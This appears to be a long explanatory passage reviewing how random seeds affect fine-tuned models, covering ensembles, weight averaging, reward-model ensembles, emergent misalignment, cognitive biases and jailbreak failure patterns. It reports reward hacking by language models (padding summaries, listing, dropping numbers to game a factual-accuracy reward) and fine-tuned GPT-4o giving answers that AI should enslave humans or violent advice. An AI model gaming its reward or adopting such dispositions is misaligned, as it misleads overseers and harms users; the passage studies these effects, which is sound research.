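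In real runs, a model that gets one subject-object swap right tends to get others right too. In the extreme case, 28% of runs would get every pair right and the rest would get every pair wrong. A majority vote of five runs would then score 100% with a probability of 14% and 0% otherwise. Voting would halve the average score but reduce the standard deviation only from 45 points to 34. Voting removes less of the seed's influence when the seed changes many answers together, as it does on HANS.

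### Averaging weights

An ensemble of M networks has to run all M of them for every answer. Weight averaging needs only one network, with the weights

θ_avg = (θ₁ + θ₂ + … + θ_M)/M

Weight averaging works only if the networks lie in the same loss basin. Fine-tuned image classifiers usually do if they start from the same pretrained weights. Fine-tuned BERT models may not, since Juneja and colleagues found loss barriers between some of them.

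Even within one basin, averaging does not favor the better rule. If one network relies only on the feature x₁ and another only on x₂, their average can rely equally on both. It gives the right answer when the features agree, but their contributions cancel when they point in opposite directions.

In *Model soups*, Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2022) averaged the weights of fine-tuned image classifiers. Developers usually fine-tune a model many times with different settings and keep only the run with the best validation accuracy. A uniform soup averages all the runs instead. A greedy soup starts with the best run and tries adding the others in order of accuracy, keeping each one only if the average does at least as well on validation data. The table shows results for 72 copies of a CLIP model, fine-tuned on ImageNet photographs and tested on five collections of unusual images, such as sketches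 and sculptures.

| Method | ImageNet | Mean of the five other collections |
|---|---|---|
| Best single run on ImageNet | 80.4% | 47.8% |
| Second-best single run | 79.9% | 43.9% |
| Uniform soup | 80.0% | 51.5% |
| Greedy soup | 81.0% | 50.8% |
| Ensemble | 81.2% | 50.8% |

The two best runs differed in accuracy by only half a point on ImageNet but by four points on the out-of-distribution images. Picking one run by its ImageNet accuracy is therefore somewhat risky, and averaging reduced that risk and raised accuracy. But the runs differed in learning rate, training length and other settings, so the gain doesn't isolate the effect of the seed.

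These are also single scores. Wortsman and colleagues added the runs to the greedy soup in three random orders and its accuracy hardly changed, but all three soups drew on the same 72 runs. Measuring how much a soup depends on the seed would require making several soups from separate sets of runs and comparing them.

The gains on text were small. BERT was fine-tuned 32 times for each of four tasks. The greedy soup did no better than the best single run on two tasks, and gained 0.5 points on the third and 0.7 on RTE, where 0.7 points is two of the 277 validation pairs. None of the four tests separates word overlap from meaning, so the results don't show how a soup of BERT runs would do on HANS.

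### Averaging with the pretrained weights

Another method averages a fine-tuned model with the pretrained model it came from. Wortsman, Ilharco and colleagues (2021), in *Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models*, call it WiSE-FT. If θ₀ is the pretrained weights and θ₁ the fine-tuned ones, the new weights are

θ = (1 − α)θ₀ + αθ₁

"Robust fine-tuning of zero-shot models" again used CLIP, which can classify photographs without fine-tuning by matching them to captions. Fine-tuning usually makes CLIP more accurate on ImageNet but less robust on unusual images. The paper averages the weights of the pretrained and fine-tuned models, with α as the fine-tuned model's share, and recommends an α of 0.5 when nothing is known about the new data. Averaging raised accuracy on five collections of unusual images by 4 to 6 points over earlier methods, and ImageNet accuracy by 1.6 points. On six further OOD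 tests, the averaged model beat the fine-tuned model by 1.7 to 23.2 points and lost at most 0.3 points on familiar data.

Averaging each run's fine-tuned weights with the pretrained weights should also bring runs closer together, because it halves the distance between two runs that started from the same pretrained weights. The runs might also behave more alike, but the main results don't show this. They are average gains, and the confidence intervals in the plots reflect the finite test sets, not the seed. In the experiments, small changes in the fine-tuning settings could greatly change accuracy on unusual images, and accuracy on familiar images did not reveal the best settings.

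WiSE-FT is harder to apply to BERT, which cannot classify sentence pairs until it has a trained output layer. Newer language models can attempt most tasks before fine-tuning. *Weight Ensembling Improves Reasoning in Language Models* (2025) used the method on Gemma-2-2B, a small Google model, to combine the varied answers of early fine-tuning checkpoints with the accuracy of later ones. The averaged model was more likely to solve a competition problem in at least one of several attempts. It also reached higher accuracy with less data when trained further with reinforcement learning. But these tests concern variety among one model's answers, not agreement between models fine-tuned with different seeds.

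### Which errors averaging can remove

Ramé, Kirchmeyer and colleagues (2022), in *Diverse Weight Averaging for Out-of-Distribution Generalization*, explain when averaging should help. They show that if the networks' weights are close together, the averaged network behaves almost like an ensemble that averages predictions. Its expected squared error is then approximately

bias² + (1/M) variance + ((M − 1)/M) covariance

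Bias is the gap between the correct answer and the average prediction over all runs the procedure could produce. Covariance is high when runs tend to make similar errors. A further term grows with the distance between the runs' weights, so the runs should make different errors but still have similar weights.

Averaging more runs reduces the variance but leaves the bias unchanged. On HANS, let a correct answer count as 1 and a wrong one as 0. If each run again has a 28% chance of being correct on every pair, a single run's expected squared error is 0.72, of which 0.52 is squared bias and 0.20 is variance. Averaging any number of runs would therefore leave an expected squared error of at least 0.52.

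Ramé and colleagues connect variance and bias to different kinds of change in the data. Variance grows when the inputs look different from the training examples, as when a classifier trained on photographs has to classify clip art. Bias grows when the relation between inputs and labels changes, for instance when a feature that went with one label in training goes with another in the test. Averaging should therefore help with the first kind of change but not the second.

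They tested the first kind on five image collections. Each collection has several parts, such as art, clip art and photographs, and they left out one part at a time as the OOD test. They did 20 fine-tuning runs with different settings and compared the run with the best validation accuracy to the average of all 20. The table gives mean OOD accuracy, with standard deviations over three repetitions in brackets.

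| Collection | Best single run on validation data | Average of 20 runs |
|---|---|---|
| PACS | 85.5% (0.5) | 88.8% (0.4) |
| VLCS | 77.6% (0.2) | 79.1% (0.2) |
| OfficeHome | 67.4% (0.6) | 71.0% (0.1) |
| TerraIncognita | 48.3% (0.8) | 48.9% (0.5) |
| DomainNet | 44.1% (0.1) | 46.1% (0.1) |

Accuracy rose on all five collections, and the spread fell on three of them. This experiment comes closer than the soup experiments to testing whether averaging makes outcomes more repeatable. However, the split between training and validation data also varied across repetitions, and three repetitions are too few to measure the spread well.

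For the second kind of change, they used ColoredMNIST, a set of colored handwritten digits. Color correlates with the label in the training data, but in the hardest test it indicates the wrong label about 90% of the time. A single run scored 10.3%, an ensemble of 20 runs scored 9.9%, and the average of their weights scored 10.6%. All three relied on color almost all the time. The standard deviations were at most 0.2 points, so these low scores were very consistent.

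On HANS, averaging could reduce the considerable differences between runs, but not the tendency of most runs to lean toward the same heuristic. McCoy and colleagues' BERT runs may not even be suitable for weight averaging, because each started with a different output layer. Ramé and colleagues gave every run the same starting output layer because, in their experiments, an average could do worse than its members if their output layers had different starting weights. Weight averaging therefore works partly because the developer has already fixed one of the things a fine-tuning seed would normally change.

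### Averaging along a single run

Stochastic weight averaging takes less computation than an ensemble because it needs only one training run. Once the network has nearly finished learning, the method continues training at a constant learning rate and averages the weights from several later points. *How Emotionally Stable is ALBERT?* (Khurana, Nalisnick and Fokkens, 2021) tested whether this makes seeds matter less. It fine-tuned the large version of ALBERT with ten seeds to classify film reviews as positive or negative, once normally and once with averaging from the third pass through the data onward.

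Averaging improved accuracy for seven of the ten seeds, but the seed that had done much worse than the rest fell from 90.8% to 89.9%. Among the other nine, mean accuracy rose from 94.6% to 94.8%, and the standard deviation, calculated from the published scores, rose from 0.32 to 0.47 points. The test had only 872 sentences, so the increase in standard deviation could easily be due to chance, but there is no sign that averaging brought the scores closer together.

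Khurana and colleagues also used Fleiss' kappa to measure whether the runs made the same mistakes. With five seeds, excluding the outlier, averaging raised kappa from 0.23 to 0.36. After they added five more seeds, it raised kappa only from 0.39 to 0.41, so the measured gain in agreement depended on the choice of seeds.

On artificial sentences that tested particular skills, averaging mostly reduced errors, but the runs kept their individual weaknesses. For example, the seeds differed most on negated positive sentences with neutral words in the middle, where averaging helped most runs but made two considerably worse. It is not surprising that the weaknesses remained, because the method averages points from a single run. If the seed has led that run toward a particular rule, the later points will probably share it.

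### Ensembles of reward models

A reward model scores a language model's answers by how much people would probably like them. Developers can use the scores to choose among answers or to train the language model. Both uses favor answers that the reward model overrates, and a language model's exploitation of such errors is called reward hacking. The answers also tend to become less like those in the reward model's training data, so the reward model's OOD behavior matters.

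Eisenstein, Nagpal and colleagues (2023), in *Helping or Herding?*, compared the two kinds of seed directly. They pretrained T5, a Google language model, five times at each of three sizes. For each task, they then fine-tuned every pretrained model into a reward model five times, which gave 25 reward models per size. Most of the training data consisted of pairs of answers in which a person had preferred one. If r(A) and r(B) are the scores of two answers, the model's probability that a person prefers A is

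σ(r(A) − r(B))

The function σ turns the difference between the two scores into a probability. Because only this difference matters, two equally good reward models could use quite different scales for the same prompt, and their median score would mean little. Eisenstein and colleagues therefore added a small penalty that kept the sum of each pair's scores near zero.

The 25 models of a given size had similar accuracy on familiar data, with standard deviations of 0.3 to 1.2 points. But they differed in which answers they scored highest. In one test, the language model wrote 64 summaries of a Reddit post, and a reward model with 3 billion weights selected the one it scored highest. By that model's own scores, this raised the average from 0.67 for a random summary to 2.88. Reward models with the same pretraining seed but different fine-tuning seeds gave the selected summaries an average of 2.63,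 and those with different pretraining seeds as well gave them 2.35. By these figures, changing the fine-tuning seed removed about 11% of the apparent improvement, and changing both seeds removed about 24%.

They then built ensembles of five reward models that differed either in pretraining seed or only in fine-tuning seed, and averaged the members' scores. Each method chose one summary from 64. The table shows how often a larger reward model scored that summary higher than one taken from the language model without selection.

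| Size of reward model | Single model | Five fine-tuning seeds | Five pretraining seeds |
|---|---|---|---|
| 220 million weights | 68.5% | 70.0% | 72.1% |
| 770 million weights | 79.2% | 81.4% | 85.0% |
| 3 billion weights | 85.3% | 87.3% | 90.0% |

At each size, ensembles with different pretraining seeds improved on single models by more than twice as much as ensembles that varied only the fine-tuning seed. The advantage was smaller for assistant replies in conversations, where the success rates at the largest size were 77.9% for single models, 80.5% with different fine-tuning seeds and 81.6% with different pretraining seeds. The larger reward model used for evaluation may share some errors with the models it scored, because it was trained on the same preferences. A separate language model that was not trained on these preferences also rated both kinds of ensemble above single models. In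 its ratings, the advantage of different pretraining seeds was significant for summaries but not for conversations.

Varying the pretraining seed helps more because averaging runs from one pretrained model does not reduce the variance from that model's seed. In Sellam and colleagues' experiment, the pretraining seed accounted for 35% of the variance in single answers on HANS. If the share were the same here, averaging five runs from one pretrained model would keep all of that variance and a fifth of the rest, or 48% of the original total. Averaging five runs from five pretrained models would leave 20%.

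Eisenstein and colleagues report the average results of the ensembles but not their spread. They also had only five pretrained models of each size, so every ensemble with different pretraining seeds had to use all five. The experiment shows that such ensembles do better on average, but not how much the result would change with five other pretraining seeds.

### Errors that every member shares

Even ensembles whose members had different pretraining seeds did not stop reward hacking. Eisenstein and colleagues trained language models on the scores of one such ensemble for each task and found several behaviors that all its members had rewarded.

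- In conversations, the share of replies written as lists rose to about 50%, although only about 8% of the replies in the preference data were lists, whether people had preferred them or not.
- Summaries of Reddit posts doubled in length and copied much longer stretches of the original.
- When the reward was for factual accuracy, summaries of news articles became shorter and left out numbers, which gave them fewer chances to be wrong.

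On the news summaries, ensembles helped only slightly, and it made little difference which seed varied. Eisenstein and colleagues suspect that every model finds the same easy strategy for factual accuracy. More generally, they suggest that ensembles show uncertainty about answers near the boundary between good and bad, but not when training pushes the answers so far that all the members make the same mistake. Similarly, 20 runs on ColoredMNIST agreed because they all relied on color.

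*WARM* (Ramé, Vieillard and colleagues, 2024) averages the weights of several reward models instead of combining their scores, so only one model has to run for each answer. The method relies on there being no loss barrier between models fine-tuned from the same pretrained model. It can therefore average over fine-tuning seeds but not over separate pretraining runs, which provided the most helpful variety in Eisenstein and colleagues' experiment. The paper reports good results on summarization but also concedes, in a passage Montti quotes in *Search Engine Journal*, that the method does not remove every misleading correlation or bias in the preference data.

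*UMM-RM* (2025) reviews later work that saves compute in other ways, such as attaching several output layers to a single shared network or training a separate set of LoRA weights for each ensemble member. The LoRA approach worked better against reward hacking in a direct comparison. That fits the pattern so far, because members that share a whole network are likely to share more of its errors. However, LoRA members still share their pretrained weights.

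### Choosing the best run instead

A developer who knows which heuristic is a concern could test every run on a diagnostic set and keep the best one. If BERT's scores on lexical overlap followed a bell curve with McCoy and colleagues' mean of 28% and SD of 12 points, the best of five runs would score about 42% on average, while a majority vote among five independent runs would score 14%. The diagnostic set can be small. With 100 subject-object swaps, sampling error would shift a typical run's score by about 4 points, well below the SD of 17 points between runs.

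Choosing the best run helps only if at least one run is good. The best of the 100 BERT runs still got 45% of the lexical overlap pairs wrong, and none got more than 4% of the passives right. The chosen run may also do badly on another test. Weber and colleagues' best network on long strings did badly on repeated symbols.

In a second model-soup experiment, with a much larger image model, Wortsman and colleagues gave single runs an unfair advantage by using each OOD test's own answers to pick the best of 58 runs for that test. The best scores on the five tests averaged 84.9%. The greedy soup averaged 85.0%, even though they chose its ingredients using only familiar data.

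On ColoredMNIST, however, selecting a single run helped more than averaging. When Ramé and colleagues selected the run using data from the hardest test, accuracy rose from 10.3% to 21.5%, while averaging all 20 runs still gave 10.6%. Adding runs to the average only when they improved accuracy on that data also gave 21.5%, so averaging gave no improvement beyond selection. A method designed to ignore features whose relation to the label changes between data sets reached 58.9% with the same kind of selection.

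The main drawback of choosing among runs is that someone must know the rival rule well enough to write examples that reveal when a model uses it. Copying a good run's representation into other runs, as Yang and Park did, has a similar drawback, because someone must first identify the good run. A developer who knows the rival rule could also add such examples to the fine-tuning data, as McCoy, Pavlick and Linzen did with HANS-like pairs. Ensembles and weight averaging don't require anyone to know the rival rule, but they can't correct a mistake that most of the runs share.

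## Seed variation when large language models are fine-tuned

Most of the experiments so far tested how small models label sentences or pictures. Developers fine-tune large language models to shape how they respond to almost anything a user types, often in several stages, together called post-training. When the training data are ambiguous, the model may therefore learn a disposition, such as a tendency to give harmful advice, rather than a labelling rule. A different seed might then produce a model with a different disposition but equally good scores on ordinary tests.

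### Emergent misalignment

Betley, Warncke and colleagues (2026), in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment*, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-4o on 6,000 requests for code, each paired with an answer that contained a security flaw and did not mention it. The fine-tuned model wrote insecure code more than 80% of the time on new requests. It also gave misaligned answers to about 20% of a set of questions unrelated to code, such as what it would do as ruler of the world. In some of these answers it wrote that AI should enslave humans, and in others it gave violent or illegal advice. The original GPT-4o never gave such answers to these questions. Betley and colleagues call this effect emergent misalignment.

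The training data fit at least two rules. A narrow rule is to write insecure code when asked for code, and a broad rule is to act harmfully whatever the request. Every training request was about code, so no example contradicted the broad rule, much as few MNLI pairs contradict the overlap heuristic.

The wording of the requests made a large difference. In a control experiment, the training answers contained the same insecure code, but the users had explicitly asked for it, for example for teaching. Models trained on these data did not become broadly misaligned. Betley and colleagues conclude that the apparent intent behind an answer matters as well as its content.

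### How far the runs differ

Betley and colleagues fine-tuned several copies of each model on insecure code.

| Model | Runs | Misaligned answers |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 3 | about 50% |
| GPT-4o | 10 | about 20% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 8 | almost none |
| GPT-3.5-turbo | 8 | very few |

They also trained eight copies of GPT-4o on number sequences with sinister associations, such as 666, and six copies of Alibaba's Qwen2.5-Coder-32B-Instruct on insecure code. With this many runs, the effect is unlikely to be a fluke of one seed. But the paper reports average rates with confidence intervals, and its text gives no rates for individual runs. For the Qwen model, it plots the range over five seeds during training. As with averages on HANS, an average of 20% could come from runs at 0% and 100%. A confidence interval for the average doesn't rule this out by itself, because it narrows with more runs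 even if their rates remain far apart.

Later work has the same limitation. *Aligned Data Can Induce Misalignment via Context Confusion* (2026) repeats its experiments with three seeds and reports the mean. *Do Emergent Misalignment Models Share a Circuit?* (2026) compares three models fine-tuned on bad medical, financial and sports advice. The models gave misaligned answers 26.8%, 34.5% and 27.3% of the time, respectively. With only one model per data set, the gap of about 8 points could come from the data or the seed.

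Unlike a BERT classifier, a language model usually picks its words partly at random, so a single run can give both harmful and harmless answers to the same question. A 20% rate of harmful answers can therefore come from mixed answers to individual questions, rather than from a run that follows the broad rule on a fifth of the questions and ignores it on the rest. This randomness is easy to average out. With 1,000 answers to a question, the number Betley and colleagues collected for some of their tests, a 20% rate would have a standard deviation of only 1.3 percentage points from chance alone.

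The choice of questions is a bigger problem. The main test in *Training large language models on narrow tasks can lead to broad misalignment* has only eight. According to the paper's supplement, GPT-4o itself judged the answers, and a score below 30 out of 100 counted as misaligned. When Betley and colleagues asked for answers formatted as Python code, the rate of misaligned answers rose, even in models that had seemed unaffected. A run that scores 0% on the original questions may therefore have learned more of the broad rule than its score suggests. In the *Peer Review File* that *Nature* published with the paper, a referee objected that on another 48 questions, every model except GPT-4o gave misaligned answers at most about 3% of the time. Betley and colleagues replied with results for GPT-4.1, which had a much higher rate.

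The same reply cites rates from other researchers that allow a rough comparison of the effects of model and data. After training on harmful medical, legal and security advice, GPT-4.1 was misaligned 48%, 40% and 51% of the time, respectively. For Qwen3-32B, another Alibaba model, the rates were 18%, 5% and 14%. The two models differed by at least 30 percentage points on each data set, while neither model's rates varied by more than 13 points across data sets. The models differ in size, pretraining and post-training, so the comparison doesn't show which of these matters.

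Small models can show the effect too. According to the reply, Turner, Soligo and colleagues found it in every model they tested, including Alibaba models with 0.5 billion to 32 billion parameters and models from Google and Meta. The rate rose with model size, except in the Google models. As on HANS, small models with very low rates may look more consistent than they are.

### Why models learn the broad rule

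If chance decided between the two rules, some runs should learn only the narrow one. Turner and Soligo (2025), in *Narrow Misalignment is Hard, Emergent Misalignment is Easy*, found it surprisingly difficult to make a model learn only the narrow rule. After they fine-tuned a language model on 6,000 examples of bad medical advice, it gave bad advice on about 60% of medical questions and misaligned answers to about 40% of general ones.

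The first approach was to add good advice on other subjects, which contradicts the broad rule. The model still became broadly misaligned when only a sixth of the data was bad medical advice. The general misalignment disappeared only when the bad advice was cut to about a twelfth of the data, and by then the model gave bad medical advice less than 5% of the time. In Warstadt and colleagues' experiments, by contrast, most networks stopped using a surface rule when at most 1% of the sentences contradicted it.

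Turner and Soligo trained models to give bad advice only about medicine by penalizing changes in their behavior on other subjects. For questions on those subjects, they added the Kullback–Leibler divergence between the original model's predictions and the fine-tuned model's to the training loss. The resulting models gave bad medical advice up to 65% of the time and no misaligned answers to the general questions. The model can therefore learn the narrow rule, but doesn't learn it through ordinary fine-tuning.

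They compared the two solutions in three ways, using three methods of fine-tuning that change different numbers of weights.

- They rescaled each solution to many sizes and measured the loss on the medical training data. The broad solution reached a lower loss, and typically did so with a smaller change to the model.
- They mixed random noise into the learned weights *x*, replacing them with √(1 − ε²)*x* + ε*y*, where *y* is noise at right angles to *x*. At every noise level ε, the narrow solution's loss rose more.
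- They started from the narrow solution, removed the penalty and continued training. The models went back to the broad solution.

The last result is the most informative about seeds. If a model drifts to the broad rule even when it starts from the narrow one, small differences in data order are unlikely to keep it at the narrow rule. This counts against strong path dependence, at least between these two rules. But the post doesn't measure how much results vary between seeds. When Turner and Soligo trained a very small set of added weights on only five examples, general misalignment appeared in some cases, so the outcome may be less predictable with very little data.

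Because the broad rule fits the training data better, this is closer to what D'Amour and colleagues call a structural failure than to underspecification.

It is not obvious why being harmful in general should help a model imitate bad medical advice. In the discussion below the post, one of the researchers suggests that the narrow rule requires the model to check whether a question is medical, and that rare mistakes in this check are costly. Suppose the broad model gives each training answer a probability of 50%, for a loss of −ln 0.5, or about 0.69. The narrow model gives nine answers in ten a probability of 90%, but misclassifies the tenth question and gives its answer only 0.1%. Its average loss is

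0.9 × 0.11 + 0.1 × 6.91 ≈ 0.79

The narrow model has the higher loss, although its average probability is 81%. Another commenter doubted this explanation because they thought language models should be good at recognizing medical questions. A third thought that a change of personality is easier to learn than a behavior that depends on the input. None of them had tested these ideas. One reader asked whether a loss barrier separates the narrow and broad solutions, but nobody in the discussion had measured this.

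### Other schedules, other data and reinforcement learning

Zhang, Weckauff and colleagues (2026), in *What Shapes Emergent Misalignment?*, looked for runs that avoided the broad rule by chance. They fine-tuned a 32-billion-parameter Alibaba model on risky financial advice with different learning-rate schedules, then searched for pairs of runs in which one had both a lower training loss and better behavior on unrelated questions. The largest such gap was small and shrank as they collected more answers, which suggests that much of it was sampling noise. They did not vary the seed, but repeatedly raising the learning rate should disturb training more than changing the data order does.

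The starting model also seems to influence which questions bring out misaligned answers. Across 1,414 ordinary user questions, the harmlessness of the pretrained model's answers had an average correlation of 0.30 with that of the fine-tuned models' answers. Zhang and colleagues could use the models' activations before fine-tuning to predict 20–50% of the variance in harmlessness between questions. Much of the rest may depend on the fine-tuning data.

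In *Persona Features Control Emergent Misalignment*, Wang, Dupré la Tour and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) fine-tuned GPT-4o on good or bad advice in eight fields, including health, law and car maintenance, and plotted three seeds individually for each data set. All the sets of bad advice caused a similar degree of misalignment, and none of the sets of good advice caused any. A version of GPT-4o without safety training gave similar results, so the broad misalignment doesn't depend on undoing that training.

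They also used reinforcement learning on o3-mini, a model that reasons in writing before it answers. The model had no bad answers to copy and received only a score, which was higher for worse advice. It became misaligned in many of the fields, so the effect is less likely to come from copying the style of the training answers. However, they compared fields and starting models, not seeds.

Wang and colleagues then looked for a common cause inside GPT-4o, using a sparse autoencoder to break the network's activations down into 2.1 million features. One feature, which they call a toxic persona, was active in every misaligned model they examined. Strengthening it made the original GPT-4o misaligned, and weakening it made the misaligned models behave better. Fine-tuning on different data thus seems to draw on the same existing feature, which would explain why runs agree. However, all these models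 came from one pretrained network, so the experiment doesn't show whether a second pretraining run would have produced the same feature.

*An Emergent Mirage* (2026) argues that the effect is more fragile than it looks. In its experiments, a few good examples seemed to realign a misaligned model at once, mainly because of a difference in answer length. When the lengths were matched, the models could become misaligned and recover repeatedly. This is sensitivity to the data rather than to the seed, but it means that two laboratories with nearly the same training recipe could get different results for reasons other than chance.

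### Cognitive biases after a swap of instruction data

Emergent misalignment is an extreme case because all the training answers are bad. *Planted in Pretraining, Swayed by Finetuning* tests models fine-tuned on ordinary instruction data for 32 human-like biases, such as overvaluing something because one owns it. Each test compares the model's answer to a neutral question with its answer to a version designed to trigger the bias. The score ranges from −1 to 1, and zero means no systematic effect.

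To test whether biases come from pretraining or from the instruction data, Itzhak, Belinkov and Stanovsky fine-tuned two pretrained models, OLMo-7B and T5-11B, on each of two instruction sets, Tulu-2 and Flan. They used three seeds for each combination, which gave 12 models. A bias that comes from the instructions should follow the instruction set when the sets are swapped, while one that comes from pretraining should stay with the pretrained model.

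The tendency to judge a valid argument by how believable its conclusion is very clearly stayed with the model. The table gives the scores for this bias for all 12 models, followed by those for four of the biases that varied most.

| Bias | Model and instructions | Seed 1 | Seed 2 | Seed 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Believability of valid arguments | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14 | −0.26 | −0.20 |
| | OLMo, Flan | −0.31 | −0.31 | −0.06 |
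| | T5, Flan | 0.09 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| | T5, Tulu-2 | 0.09 | 0.10 | 0.06 |
| Preferring the status quo | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.53 | −0.44 | 0.27 |
| Giving more weight to bad news | OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.03 | −0.68 | 0.10 |
| Overvaluing what one owns | T5, Flan | 0.34 | −0.37 | −0.51 |
| Favoring one's own group | T5, Flan | −0.04 | −0.08 | 0.67 |

The lower rows look much more like BERT on HANS. The three OLMo models trained on Tulu-2 scored 45% or 46% on MMLU, and the three T5 models trained on Flan all scored 51%, but changing the seed could reverse the direction of a bias. This is hard to see in averages over all 32 biases, because many were close to zero under every seed. The mean SD across seeds, calculated from the published tables, was 0.10 for OLMo with Tulu-2 and 0.13 for T5 with Flan.

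To compare whole patterns of bias, the researchers grouped the models by pretrained model and then by instruction data. They measured each grouping with the silhouette score. If *a* is a model's average distance to the others in its group and *b* its average distance to the other group, its score is

(*b* − *a*) / max(*a*, *b*)

A score near 1 means tight, well-separated groups, and a score near 0 means no real grouping.

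| Grouping | 32 average scores per model | 6,000 scores for separate scenarios |
|---|---|---|
| Random | 0.014 | 0.006 |
| By instruction data | 0.028 | 0.034 |
| By pretrained model | 0.104 | 0.066 |

The biases follow the pretrained model more than the data, and the researchers found the same pattern in six models that other groups had fine-tuned from Llama 2 and Mistral. But 0.104 is still a low score. In the first column, models with the same pretraining were 1.18 apart on average, compared with 1.33 for models with different pretraining. It is fair to call pretraining the main source of the biases when comparing it with the instruction data, but much of each model's pattern comes from something else, including the seed.

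The study also doesn't isolate the effect of chance in pretraining. OLMo and T5 differ in architecture, size and training text, and the study included only one pretraining run of each. A second OLMo pretraining run with a new seed might have had different biases.

### Refusals after repeated pretraining

Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026), in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, varied the pretraining run. They pretrained billion-weight models on 25 different mixtures of text, with three seeds per mixture. They gave each model the same safety post-training twice, with different seeds, which produced 150 models. They measured how often each one failed to refuse 3,212 jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get a model to comply with a harmful request.

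They calculated the correlation between failure rates for each pair of models. Each rate came from only 20 answers, which lowers the correlation even between identical models. They corrected for this by dividing the measured correlation by √(ρ₁ρ₂), where ρ₁ and ρ₂ measure how repeatable each model's rates are. With a measured correlation of 0.72 and a repeatability of 0.9 for both models, the corrected value would be 0.8.

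| What differs between the two models | Mean correlation |
|---|---|
| Post-training seed only | 0.984 |
| Pretraining seed | 0.811 |
| Pretraining seed and pretraining text | 0.779 |

Two copies of one pretrained model failed on almost the same prompts. Using a new pretraining run changed which prompts failed much more, and also changing the pretraining text added little further difference. The ranking of these effects was the same for all 25 mixtures. The gap between using the same pretrained model and using a new pretraining run persisted with different safety data and in smaller models.

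The pretraining text accounted for 49% of the variance in overall failure rates, the pretraining run for 32% and the post-training seed for 19%, although all three figures have wide margins of error. Among models with the same pretraining text, the pretraining run accounted for about 63% of the variance. The post-training seed matters more for the overall failure rate than for the pattern of weak points, because correlations between patterns ignore any change that affects all prompts alike. A new seed can make a model somewhat more or less likely to refuse in general and leave the pattern almost the same.

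Chang and colleagues also repeated one pretraining run twice with its original seed, on different hardware and software. The new models were barely more similar to the original, or to each other, than models trained with different seeds. Copies of a pretrained model therefore share the outcome of one run, and reusing the seed doesn't reproduce that outcome. Yang and Park's good runs may likewise have depended on more than their seeds.

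This is the strongest evidence so far that chance in pretraining affects behavior after ordinary post-training. Still, the models are small by current standards and were post-trained without reinforcement learning. Whether a model refuses a prompt also doesn't show which of two rules it follows.

### What carries over from BERT

Large language models face the same problem as BERT, since several rules can fit their fine-tuning data. Researchers disagree about how far this comparison applies to goals. One of *Nature*'s referees argued that emergent misalignment is ordinary goal misgeneralization, in which a model infers the wrong objective from its training. In the *Peer Review File*, Betley and colleagues agree that the two are related but say it is hard to claim that these models have goals, because their harmful behavior doesn't seem to be directed at anything. Their experiments show that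 a narrow data set can produce a broad disposition, but not whether the seed could determine which of two goals a model learns.

Unlike BERT, which has to infer its task from the labels, a large language model can be told the task in its prompt. In Betley and colleagues' control experiment, the training prompts said that the user wanted insecure code for a class, and this was enough to prevent the model from becoming broadly misaligned. Clear instructions should therefore remove some of the ambiguity that made BERT's runs diverge, but only where developers know what to specify.

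Fine-tuning a language model also usually keeps the output layer from pretraining, as in Yang and Park's experiment, which removes a source of randomness that BERT's runs have. This may partly explain why the post-training seed had so little effect on which prompts a model refused in Chang and colleagues' study, while the fine-tuning seed caused most of the disagreement on single questions in Zhong and colleagues' BERT models. But the two studies also measured different things. Chang and colleagues averaged 20 answers, which removes much of the noise that a single label contains.

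Current models learn from far more text than BERT did, which probably gives them stronger preferences between rules. Fehlauer and colleagues found that larger models make more similar predictions late in pretraining, which is consistent with this. A stronger shared preference makes runs more alike but not necessarily better, because the preference can be for a harmful rule, such as broad misalignment. If seeds matter most where preferences are weak, that could explain why some biases changed direction in OLMo and T5.

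More post-training could reduce or increase variation between seeds. Additional data can determine behavior that earlier stages left undetermined, but each stage adds its own randomness. Small differences from before post-training can also persist. Chang and colleagues cite an experiment in which copies of one model that differed only in the last 1% of their pretraining text refused differently after identical post-training.

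Some trained behaviors are very stable across seeds. In Kirouane and Petrocheilos' experiment, the models from all three seeds always reasoned in Greek and at similar length, even though their accuracy differed. The training data left no doubt about which language to use, so the language did not depend on the seed.

### What a single released model can show

When a developer releases a model, users get the result of one pretraining run and one course of post-training. As Sellam and colleagues argued about BERT, tests of that one model give little evidence of what the same procedure would produce again. Suppose each run has the same independent chance *q* of acquiring a bad disposition. If *n* runs all turn out well, the highest value of *q* that is still plausible at the usual 95% level is

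*q* = 1 − 0.05^(1/*n*)

If every fine-tuning run succeeds, the one-sided 95% upper confidence bound on the failure rate is 95% for one run, 63% for three and 26% for ten. One good model can therefore come from a procedure that usually fails. Even ten good runs do not rule out a failure rate of one in five, and if all ten start from the same pretrained weights, they provide little evidence about the risk from pretraining.

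The OpenAI experiment with three seeds doesn't fill this gap, because every run started from a finished GPT-4o. It shows how consistently that model responds to further training, but not whether training GPT-4o again would have produced the same dispositions. A developer could test this by repeating the post-training, including any reinforcement learning, several times from the same pretrained weights and publishing each run's results on tests of behavior outside the training data. This would take far less compute than repeating the pretraining, but it would miss the variation that comes from pretraining, which Chang and colleagues found to be larger.

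Detecting small differences would take many runs. Kirouane and Petrocheilos estimate that they would need about 11 seeds per recipe to confirm their largest improvement, 6.3 points, and about 40 for an improvement of 3.2 points. Large differences, such as a bias that changes direction, could show up in far fewer runs.
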